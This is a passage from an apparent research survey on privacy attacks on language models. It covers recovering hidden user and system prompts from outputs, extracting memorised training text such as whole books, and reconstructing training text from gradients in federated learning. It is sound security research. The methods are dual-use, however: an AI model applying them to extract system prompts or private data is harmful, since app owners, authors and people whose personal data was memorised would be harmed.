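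The gain requires more queries. At about 4,200 log-probabilities per step, 64 steps of Llama-2 7B require roughly 270,000 values, compared with 32,000 for one full distribution. PILS did worse on the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, recovering 33% of prompts exactly with 32 steps, compared with 45% for Llama-2 Chat. Less training may explain part of the gap, since the inverter for the newer model made 50 passes through the data instead of 100.

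Later steps help partly because a reply often repeats the prompt. The PILS researchers traced when each word of a hidden prompt became recoverable. "Afraid" became recoverable after the reply contained "fear", but "felt" became recoverable after "have", so a related word was not always necessary. The effect is stronger for prompts that ask for code. With Llama-2 Chat, one inverter recovered 23% of these prompts exactly from 16 steps and 57% from 32. In one example, the model opened with a pleasantry and then restated the whole task, which would take it past the sixteenth token.

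Base models tend to repeat the prompt word for word. Asking base Llama-2 directly for its prompt, using the most successful of 20 wordings, recovered 62% of the coding prompts, more than PILS did. The same approach recovered none from the chat version, which tends to paraphrase. But repetition can't explain every successful recovery, because logit2text recovered nearly a quarter of the chat model's prompts from probabilities computed before the reply began.

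### A single reply

An attacker often sees only one reply, such as a chatbot's answer that someone has shared in a post. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* tests this case for an attacker who also has the target model's weights. Its method, Inv2A, uses the target model as the decoder. The researchers keep the target's weights fixed and train only a T5 encoder and a connecting layer, which convert the reply into vectors from which the target generates the prompt. They first train the encoder to produce similar vectors for different replies to the same prompt, then train it on pairs of replies and prompts.

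The experiment used eight instruction datasets, with 15,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts from each, and Llama-2 7B Chat as the target. Inv2A recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 42. Output2prompt, limited to the same single reply, recovered 4.0% exactly, with a BLEU of 35. GPT-4o, shown four examples and asked for the prompt, recovered 4.3% exactly.

The target model's weights seem to matter less than the method's design suggests. When the researchers used Qwen2, a different pretrained model, as the decoder instead of the target, BLEU fell only from 35.2 to 33.4 and the exact-match rate from 6.65% to 6.55% in a separate test. Most of the benefit apparently comes from using a capable language model as the decoder, and anyone can download such a model.

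*PTP* (previous-token prediction), from July 2026, does not need the target model's weights. Its inverter is an ordinary language model that generates text in reverse. The researchers started the target, Qwen3-0.6B, from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary and let it continue to 256 tokens. They reversed the order of the tokens and trained a new model of the same design, from random weights, to predict the next token of the reversed text. One pass through the vocabulary takes about 38 million tokens and an hour on one graphics processor. They then fine-tuned the inverter on 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, and tested it on 100 more. These prompts were about 25 to 30 tokens long.

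The paper describes the result as near-exact and reports an exact-match score of 64.8, which can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full. A fully recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average token F1 would then be at least 64.8, but the paper reports 63.6. The exact-match score is more likely some measure of correct tokens. The paper's token F1 also seems to differ from the usual one, since output2prompt scores 21 on it but 70 on ROUGE-L, which is normally stricter.

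Results on the other metrics were more mixed. On the same prompts, *PTP*'s backward model scored 63 on BLEU against output2prompt's 41, but output2prompt was slightly ahead on ROUGE-L (70 against 67) and cosine similarity (89 against 86). The backward model therefore reproduced longer runs of text word for word, while output2prompt captured about as much of the wording and meaning overall. The backward model's averages combine many nearly perfect reconstructions with a smaller group that scored poorly. One reconstruction with a middling score contained the whole of a request for advice on a Pinterest advertising campaign, followed by a question the user had never asked.

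Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, have a large language model propose prompts that could explain a few observed replies, then improve the candidates with a search modelled on genetic algorithms. This avoids training an inverter. They report prompts closer to the originals in meaning and function than those from earlier methods. When *PTP* ran the strongest version of this method on its 100 test prompts, the proposed prompts scored only 2 in BLEU and 65 in cosine similarity. But when fed back into Qwen, they produced replies with a cosine similarity of 89 to the original replies, about the same as the backward model's prompts did. This kind of search may be enough to reproduce a prompt's effect while recovering its wording poorly.

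### System prompts

An attacker trying to recover a system prompt can choose what to ask the model and collect different replies. Zhang and colleagues made four ordinary requests, such as asking the assistant to describe itself, and obtained 64 short statements for each prompt. They had no large public collection of system prompts, so they took the names and descriptions of 26,000 apps from the GPT Store, OpenAI's catalogue of custom chatbots, and had GPT-3.5 write a prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They trained on 25,000 of these synthetic prompts and tested on 1,000.

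They also tested on 29 real GPT Store prompts from a public collection and on 103 public prompts that assign the model a role. They ran the prompts through the GPT-3.5 API and inverted the replies, rather than attacking the live apps, which ran on GPT-4.

The table gives results without fine-tuning on the public prompts. PILS had one question per prompt, and Inv2A had eight replies.

| Source | System prompts | Target | BLEU | Token F1 |
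|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Synthetic | GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 73.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real GPT Store | GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 37.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Role prompts | GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 28.8 |
| *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* | Real GPT Store | Llama-2 Chat | 10.8 | 34.1 |
| *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* | Role prompts | Llama-2 Chat | 7.7 | 38.3 |
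| *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* | Synthetic | Llama-2 Chat | 24.3 | 53.3 |

The synthetic prompts all have the same author and a similar format and length, which probably makes them easier to recover. BLEU scores for real GPT Store prompts are about a sixth as high. Prompts are almost never recovered exactly. Inv2A exactly recovered two of 500 synthetic prompts (0.4%), and output2prompt recovered none of them.

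Zhang and colleagues argue that cloning an app only requires a prompt with the same meaning, and their cosine similarities are high, at 98 for the synthetic prompts and 90 for the real ones. But a failed attack in *Language Model Inversion*, with a BLEU below 3, still had a cosine similarity of 75 with the same sentence encoder. Missing material also barely lowers the score. When the synthetic prompts averaged 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged only 204, yet the similarity was 97.

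Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the original and recovered prompts were likely to produce similar outputs. It answered yes for 99% of the synthetic prompts and 66% of the real ones. GPT-4o is an unreliable judge here, because fine-tuning on 50 role prompts improved every text score on that set but lowered the share of yes answers from 77% to 55%.

PILS also did much worse on system prompts than on user prompts, even after fine-tuning on 50 examples, which raised its token F1 to 44 on the GPT Store prompts and 51 on the role prompts. The researchers suggest that models learn in post-training not to reveal their system prompts. The system prompts also differed from the inverter's original training data, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

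Some instructions have no effect on the replies an attacker collects. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the assistant to act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and then as a technology forecaster. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword would recover only the historian instruction. Worked examples inside a system prompt are also hard to recover exactly.

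### Other models and unfamiliar prompts

Text-based inverters transfer to new targets better than those that use probabilities. The logit2text inverter for base Llama-2 7B had a token F1 of 78 on its own target, but 55 on the 13B version and 53 on the 70B. It can't process the output of a model with a different vocabulary. PILS gets around this by finding the activation in the original target that best reproduces the new model's logits on the tokens the two models share, and passing the result to the inverter. From Llama-2 Chat to Mistral 7B, this gave a token F1 of 38, while output2prompt, which uses only text, reached 61. The PILS researchers suspect that their inverter relies on features specific to the model it was trained on.

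Transfer between models reduces exact recovery most. Output2prompt's exact-match rate fell from 21% on Llama-2 Chat to 9% on GPT-3.5 and 6% on Gemma 2B, although cosine similarity stayed above 92. Its system-prompt inverter, trained on GPT-3.5, transferred well to some much larger models, with a token F1 of 69 on Llama-3 70B, compared with 75 on GPT-3.5. The backward model in *PTP* lost more, with BLEU dropping from 63 on Qwen to 17 on Llama-2 Chat, whose tokenizer divides text differently.

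Performance drops similarly on prompts unlike those in the training data. Without further training, output2prompt recovered almost no ShareGPT prompts exactly, and its token F1 was 30. When *PTP* fine-tuned its inverter on Instructions-2M instead of ShareGPT, the inverter's BLEU on ShareGPT fell to 26.

PILS's recovery rate depended heavily on the type of prompt. With Llama-2 Chat as the target and 64 steps, PILS exactly recovered 60% of the prompts from a coding dataset it was not trained on, but 13% of those from Anthropic HH, a set of requests to an assistant that includes many toxic ones. With 32 steps, the rate on Anthropic HH was 35% for base Llama-2 and 10% for the chat version. The chat model refuses some of these requests, and a refusal may repeat little of what the user wrote.

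### Hiding the probabilities and other defences

Removing logit bias from an API would stop an attacker from looking up arbitrary probabilities, and the PILS paper recommends this as a defence against its own attack. Some providers have deprecated the feature, which leaves honest customers with less control. *Language Model Inversion* called text-only output at temperature 0 the only "foolproof" protection. Its text baseline never recovered a prompt exactly, which seemed to support this claim.

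The later results contradict the first half of that claim. Output2prompt, Inv2A and *PTP* all work from text, and Inv2A exactly recovered one in ten user prompts from a single reply. Temperature 0 weakens output2prompt against a hidden user prompt, because repeating the query gives the same reply each time. It protects a system prompt less, because the attacker can get different replies by asking different questions.

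Changing the temperature is a poor defence because it affects the attacks differently. Logit2text works best at a temperature of 1 and gets worse as the temperature rises or falls. Output2prompt did better at 1.5 than at 1.0 because its 64 replies varied more. Inv2A, with only one reply, did slightly better at a lower temperature, recovering 6.9% of prompts word for word at 0.5 and 4.6% at 2.0. A provider that raised the temperature enough to defeat Inv2A would also give its customers much less coherent text.

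Zhang and colleagues point out that filters for suspicious queries don't help against attacks that use only normal questions, though they did not test any filters. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* tried adding random noise inside the model's first layer. This hindered inversion more than changes to the sampling did, but the setting that best balanced protection and output quality still reduced the BLEU score of the model's own outputs by about 8%.

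## Laboratory tests of extracting memorised training text

To extract memorised text, an attacker must find an input that makes the model reproduce it, then show that the output came from the training data and isn't a good guess. Most laboratory studies use open-weight models, because anyone can compute the probabilities these models assign to text, and researchers often know at least part of their training data.

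### The GPT-2 experiment

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues ran the founding experiment in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They attacked the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each and searched them for signs of memorisation rather than for any particular text. A third of the samples started from an empty prompt, a third used very random sampling for the first 20 tokens, and a third started with five to ten tokens from other web pages.

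High probability alone was a poor sign of memorisation, because models also give high probability to repetitive text. The team did better by comparing the model's probability with a second measure of predictability, such as how much the compression program zlib could shrink the text. Zlib shrinks repetitive text a lot, so a text that the model predicts easily but zlib can hardly shrink was probably in the training data. Among samples that started from an empty prompt, probability alone gave 9 memorised texts per 100 candidates, and the comparison with zlib gave 59.

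The team applied six such rankings to each of the three sets of samples and took 100 candidates from each combination. Web searches and OpenAI's check against the training data confirmed 604 distinct memorised texts among the 1,800 candidates. News items (109) and log files (79) were the largest groups, and 16 texts contained private individuals' contact details. The team also extended one fragment of program code to a whole file of 1,450 lines.

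The experiment showed that GPT-2 had memorised individual documents, although many people had assumed that a model that performed almost as well on new text as on its training text would not. It gives a poor estimate of how much GPT-2 memorised, because the team checked only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples. Extraction also depended heavily on the input. The team found 273 of the memorised texts by prompting GPT-2 with short extracts from web pages. The model did not reliably reproduce any of these texts from the same short extract, but it reliably reproduced nearly all of them when given everything that had preceded the memorised passage.

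### The prefix test

In most later studies, researchers prompt the model with the text that precedes the passage they want to extract. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 (the prefix), and compare the next 50 tokens it generates with the remaining 50 (the suffix). Fifty tokens are roughly 25 to 40 words. The test suits base models, which continue the text they are given. Commercial chatbots tend to reply to it instead, so extracting text from them takes other methods.

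Anyone who runs this test already has the training text, so the test measures what a model has memorised more than what an attacker could extract. Most researchers have used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token, and counted a success only if all 50 tokens matched.

Greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The model's most likely token matched the training text for 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely. Greedy decoding took the wrong token and never returned to the original text. If it had taken the correct one, every remaining token of the passage would have been the most likely. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step produces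 the whole passage in 16.2% of tries.

Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* per try, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least once in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on each try, the chance that the passage appears at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker needs about 300 tries to raise that chance to 95%. Researchers who already have the text can calculate the per-try probability without sampling, by feeding the text to the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. A probability of 1% is high for a 50-token passage, because it requires an average probability of about 91% per token.

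On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were part of Pythia's training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 3.07% from the 12-billion-parameter model. With unlimited tries, the figures were 9.04% and 16.07%. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models; for example, Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling.

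Greedy decoding can also overstate how much memorised text an ordinary user would see. When every token in a passage is only slightly more likely than its alternatives, greedy decoding always outputs the passage, but sampling rarely does. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed 17 attempts per passage before the share of passages with a 50% chance of appearing came close to the greedy rate.

### Model size, repetition and prefix length

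*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured three influences on extraction in the GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. The researchers deliberately sampled many passages that occur often in the Pile, so their percentages are useful for comparing conditions but far too high as estimates for the whole collection.

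A tenfold increase in model size raised the extraction rate by 19 percentage points. Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, so to measure that effect the team ran the same test on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Better prediction can therefore explain only a small part of the result.

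Extraction also rose steadily with the number of copies of a text in the training data. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues had found a natural example in GPT-2's data, a single web page that repeated certain Reddit links different numbers of times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced all ten of the listed links that occurred at least 33 times, the 345-million-parameter version reproduced four of them, and the 117-million-parameter version none. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 12 passes through the data, so a link with 33 occurrences came up about 400 times.

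Observations like these can't fully separate repetition from other causes, because text that people copy often may also be easier to predict. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, choosing at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Further 1-billion-parameter models, which received the texts during different phases of training, could forget texts that appeared early and did not return. A text therefore doesn't become extractable at a fixed number of copies.

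The third influence is prefix length. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their sample from the 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450 tokens. A longer prefix leaves fewer plausible continuations. A provider could reduce extraction by limiting prompt length, but an auditor who uses short prefixes will miss much of what a model has memorised.

### Whole books

Extraction rates vary widely between individual works, which averages do not show. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters and computed the probability that a model would generate the last 50 tokens (the suffix)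 given the first 50. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, coverage was as follows.

| Model | Suffix probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

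Meta had trained Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, but at the study's usual threshold of 0.1%, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, never reached 0.4% in the same comparison. The extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B across random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%, yet the model had memorised essentially all of *1984*. The team chose half the books at random and the other half deliberately, including many popular titles, so the results don't show what share of Books3 the models memorised.

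Model size alone does not explain the differences. For *The Alchemist*, coverage was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but about 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B. Within the Llama family, newer versions usually memorised more than older ones of similar size. Based on corpus size alone, the *Hubble* results would suggest that Llama 3 memorised less than its predecessors, because Meta trained it on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens. Meta may have included more copies of popular books or repeated them more often, but the study can't confirm this.

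The test supplies 50 correct tokens before every suffix, so high coverage does not by itself mean that someone could generate the whole book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They supplied the book's first six tokens and then fed the model only its own output, except that their program added the next chapter heading whenever the model produced its end-of-text marker. They used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step instead of one. The output matched the 304-page book with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 means identical, and most differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most books they tested.

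### Copies with small differences

An exact match of 50 tokens is a strict requirement. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts continuations within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. Adding up the probabilities of all such continuations is impossible in practice, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token passage differ from it in two tokens or fewer.

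The team's method keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final ones that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near-copy, since the search may discard some near-copies. The method takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% by sampling would take about 100,000 samples.

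The next table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data.

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% per try | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing either small differences from the training text or many tries more than doubled the greedy exact-match rate, and allowing both quadrupled it. All the rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model was trained.

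Larger models had more passages that could be extracted only as near-copies. For *The Great Gatsby*, there were 76 such passages with Llama 2 7B and 1,606 with Llama 2 70B. The 70B model could not produce the exact text of four-fifths of the 1,606, because sampling was limited to the 40 most likely tokens at each step and at least one token in the text was not among them. For one passage that failed the exact test, the model's version differed from the book only by a space after a dash and appeared in 78% of tries.

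A difference of five edits is trivial in a passage from a novel but may matter in personal data, where it is enough to change a name or a phone number. Near-verbatim extraction rates are therefore better evidence about copyright than about privacy.

### Text before the prefix

In practice, a prefix often follows other text, such as documents that a search system has added to the prompt. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text prevents extraction. For 50,000 passages of web text, they computed the probability that each of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters assigned to a 32-token suffix. They tested each prefix alone, after the most closely related document in a collection of 67,655, and after the least related.

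The added document lowered the overall extraction rate, but it mostly affected passages near the threshold, pushing some below it and, less often, lifting others above it. Passages well above the threshold almost always stayed above it, and results became more stable as the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens. Retrieval therefore does little to protect strongly memorised text, and tests of isolated prefixes miss some passages that can be extracted only when a document is added.

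This study's threshold is very low, however. Its main analysis counts a passage as extractable if the logarithm of its probability is above −16, or about one success in nine million tries, so few attackers could use a passage near that limit.

### When a match is evidence of memorisation

All these studies treat reproduction of a text as a sign that the model memorised it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) challenges this with examples such as a list of consecutive dates, the letters of the alphabet separated by dashes, and the US presidents with their terms of office. A capable model can continue the dates or the alphabet from the pattern alone.

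*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The researchers gave the model 25-token prefixes from its training data and identified passages where it reproduced the next 25 tokens. They then removed every exact copy of 1,000 of these passages from the data and trained a new model. If the new model still completes a passage, it can't have learned it from an exact copy, but it could have learned it from a near-copy. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in slightly different versions.

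Against the objection, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a near-copy in the training data is in effect the same text, so completing a famous passage from the US Constitution is memorisation. This answers the objection for quotations and licences, but not for dates and alphabets.

They also criticise studies that overstate memorisation by counting very short matches or using prompts that give away the answer. An extreme example is asking a chat model to repeat a sentence, which it will do whether or not the sentence was in its training data. OLMo 2 32B Instruct repeated text from its training data and text from outside it at equal rates.

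Their remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that was not in the training data. A control passage can't have been memorised, so its score shows how far ordinary predictability can go. For a passage with score *s* and *N* control passages, they compute

p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least s) / (N + 1)

Suppose a researcher uses 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. A passage then counts as memorised only if at most nine controls score at least as high, because (1 + 9)/1,000 is 1%. If the passage were new to the model and comparable to the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it would land in the top ten 1% of the time.

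Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 controls from 2024, after the cutoff. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token suffixes from the training data. It also reproduced 1.84% of those from the controls, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. For 50-token suffixes the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single control counted in the 0.04% turned out to have been in the training data. The objection is therefore serious for short matches but weak for 50-token ones.

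The same pattern appeared when they used probabilities. A 10-token suffix needed a probability above 95% to count as memorised, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 1 in 110,000. Satvaty and colleagues used a threshold for 32 tokens that is about 80 times lower than the 50-token threshold. Their models and texts were different, but some of the passages they call extractable may be predictable without having been memorised.

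The 2025 book results are much more reliable. When the team tested books published after Llama 3.1 was trained, no passages came near the 0.1% threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

The remedy depends on finding good controls. Articles from 2024 may differ from earlier ones in ways that affect their scores, and some texts have no close match because their author is dead, as with Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories. Controls can also contain old text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the recent novel used as the control for *The Hunger Games*, quotes Poe's "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove the quoted lines before setting a threshold. Any such quotations they miss raise the threshold and make the test more conservative.

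### Memorised but out of reach

For individual books, Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a later one by the same author and set the threshold for memorisation at the highest score in the later book. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By these thresholds, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. One control book isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate, and another might have scored higher. But 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when the team made the threshold 100,000 times stricter.

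Much of this text is too improbable for an attacker to extract by sampling. For a 95% chance of producing a passage whose probability is 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand tries per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 tries per passage, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% allowing small differences. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with controls and a realistic number of tries would almost certainly produce it.

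The distinction matters in court, where more than a hundred lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. By that standard, a book that a model can write out from its opening words would be strong evidence of a copy, while a passage that it produces once in a million attempts would be weak evidence, even though it proves memorisation.

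## Recovering training batches from gradients

An attacker who sees a gradient during training can try to recover every text in the batch, whereas extraction works after training and recovers only text that the model has memorised. In federated learning, the server has the current weights and each client's gradient, so it can compute the gradient of any text it guesses and compare the result with what the client sent.

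The attackers in this section are honest-but-curious. Except where noted, they see the exact gradient of one batch.

### Gradient matching

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, turned this comparison into a search, which later papers call DLG. Let F be the model, W its weights, ℓ the loss, and x and y the private input and its label. The client sends the gradient ∇W, and the attacker looks for

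x\*, y\* = arg min over x′, y′ of ‖ ∂ℓ(F(x′, W), y′)/∂W − ∇W ‖²

The attacker fills x′ and y′ with random numbers, computes the gradient they would produce, and measures its squared distance from the real gradient. The attacker then changes x′ and y′ slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and repeats, keeping the weights fixed. Each step differentiates a gradient, so the model must be twice differentiable, as most neural networks are.

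In a one-weight example of the procedure, the model multiplies its input x by w = 1 and the loss is ½(wx)², so the gradient for w is x². If the client's input is 3, the server receives a gradient of 9. An attacker who guesses 2 gets a gradient of 4, whose squared distance from 9 is 25. One step of gradient descent on that squared distance, with step size 0.01, moves the guess to 2.4, which has a gradient of 5.76 and a squared distance of about 10.5. Further steps approach 3. An attacker who starts at −2 will instead approach −3, which has the same gradient as 3, so the starting point can determine which input the attacker recovers.

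Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel. For text, they attacked a BERT model with random weights as it learned to fill in masked words. Because tokens can't change by small amounts, they adjusted embeddings and finally replaced each one with the nearest row of the embedding matrix. After 30 steps they had recovered nearly all of three sentences from the website of the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

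Three sentences are too few to estimate a success rate. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) later tested DLG on 100 short sentences with a pretrained BERT and measured a ROUGE-1 of 59. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, was only 8, so the attack recovered many of the words but rarely their order.

Larger batches are also harder to recover. A batch of eight texts can be ordered in 40,320 ways, all with the same gradient, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that this leaves the search without a clear direction. In experiments on images, the search converged when it updated one example at a time instead of the whole batch, though larger batches still needed more steps.

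The label is easier to recover than the text. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) noted that DLG does not consistently find the right label and showed that an attacker can read it from the gradient. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to each class's score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct, so for a single example only the correct class has a negative derivative.

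### Why text is harder than images

*TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons why text is harder to recover than images. First, each position in a text has more possible values. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, while one colour channel of a pixel usually has 256 levels. Second, a slightly wrong token number gives an unrelated word, but a slightly wrong pixel is invisible. Third, the sensitive part of a text may be a single name or date, which the attacker has to recover exactly, whereas a picture stays recognisable with many faulty pixels.

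Searching over embeddings allows small adjustments, but the search can stop at a point that corresponds to no token. Balunović and colleagues also saw the embeddings grow steadily longer during the search. They attribute this to attention, which depends mostly on a vector's direction and so does little to keep its length realistic.

An attacker who recovers the right words may still get their order wrong. If position has little influence on the model's output, the same words in a different order produce nearly the same gradient. Balunović and colleagues give the example of "weather is nice" and "nice weather is", which may match the observed gradient about equally well. Turning one into the other requires moving a whole word, which small changes to embeddings rarely achieve.

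### Changing the distance and adding a language model

Deng and colleagues changed how the attacker measures distance. Most entries of a pretrained model's gradient are close to zero and a few are large, so the large ones dominate a squared distance and the early search ignores the rest. TAG adds the sum of absolute differences, which gives small entries more influence. If G is the observed gradient at one layer and G′ is the guess's gradient, the distance is

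D = ‖G′ − G‖₂ + α ‖G′ − G‖₁

The factor α is larger for early layers, which are closer to the input.

Across three datasets, TAG recovered an average of 29% of tokens from a four-layer version of BERT and 50% from the 24-layer BERT-large. The paper's higher figure of 88.9% comes from one sentence, in which the attack recovered eight of nine tokens. On a six-layer model with random weights, TAG recovered 34% of tokens from sentences of about 10 words but 23% from sentences of more than 50. Deng and colleagues also report that a smaller vocabulary increases leakage, but they took the smaller vocabulary from a Chinese version of BERT, so the two they compared differ in more than size.

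LAMP deals with word order directly by alternating two kinds of search. In the continuous phase, the attacker adjusts embeddings to match the gradient, with a penalty if their average length drifts from that of real embeddings. In the discrete phase, the attacker swaps two tokens or moves a token, a phrase or the start of the sentence. The attacker keeps a change if it lowers

gradient distance + length penalty + λ × (how improbable GPT-2 finds the text)

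where λ sets the weight of the language model. Most runs alternated 75 continuous steps with 200 trial rearrangements, up to 2,000 continuous steps in total.

The table shows Balunović and colleagues' results for single texts with BERT-base. CoLA contains short example sentences from linguistics publications. Rotten Tomatoes contains sentences from film reviews, typically 14 to 27 words long in this test.

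| Attack | CoLA, ROUGE-1 | CoLA, ROUGE-2 | Rotten Tomatoes, ROUGE-1 | Rotten Tomatoes, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 59.3 | 7.7 | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| TAG | 78.9 | 10.2 | 60.3 | 3.5 |
| LAMP | 89.6 | 51.9 | 64.7 | 16.3 |

LAMP mainly improves word order. For one CoLA sentence, about Mary never having kissed a man taller than John, TAG recovered most of the words but in the wrong order, while LAMP recovered the sentence exactly. Rearranging helps only if the attacker can recognise a better order, which LAMP does with a language model. Without that model, LAMP's ROUGE-2 on CoLA fell from 52 to 27, slightly below its score without any rearranging.

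Deng and colleagues found that small models resist gradient attacks better, but LAMP recovered more CoLA words from a six-layer model (ROUGE-1 of 94) than from the 12-layer BERT-base. The apparent resistance of small models was therefore at least partly due to the weakness of older attacks.

Balunović and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows each text's label and length, and argued that an attacker who didn't could try every possibility. Even with this information, LAMP's ROUGE-2 score on Rotten Tomatoes was only 4 for batches of four.

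### Training a network to invert gradients

An attacker can train a network on pairs of gradients and texts instead of running a new search for every gradient. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this for single texts in *Learning To Invert*. A BERT gradient was too large to use as input, with about 86 million entries even when the embedding matrix stayed fixed. They randomly assigned the entries to far fewer bins and summed each bin, which cut the input to 1% of its size.

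On CoLA, the trained network put 62% of tokens in the right position, compared with 8% for TAG. It still reached 52% when trained on random words drawn according to their frequency, so most of its success came from the gradient rather than from knowledge of sentence structure.

However, the network learns to invert gradients from one set of weights, and in federated learning the weights change every round. An attacker might have to retrain the network often, and each training run took about three hours in this study.

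The same experiments show that gradient matching is fragile. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, TAG recovered 74% of tokens from the full gradient of a small three-layer model. When the client sent only the sign of each gradient entry, TAG recovered 100%, although signs contain less information. Wu and colleagues conclude that matching the signs happened to give the search a better objective. The same change made TAG's results on CoLA much worse.

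### Starting from the set of words

*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced FILM, an attack that does not match gradients. It starts with the gradient of the embedding matrix. The model looks up a row of this matrix only if the corresponding token occurs in the batch, so the rows with non-zero gradients reveal which tokens the batch contains, but not their order or which text each came from.

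FILM then builds a sentence with beam search, using only words from the recovered set and ranking continuations by their probability under the model being attacked. It penalizes repeated pairs of words because the attacker doesn't know how often each word occurs. Finally, FILM rearranges phrases and words to make the sentence more probable and its gradient smaller. Recovering one sentence takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

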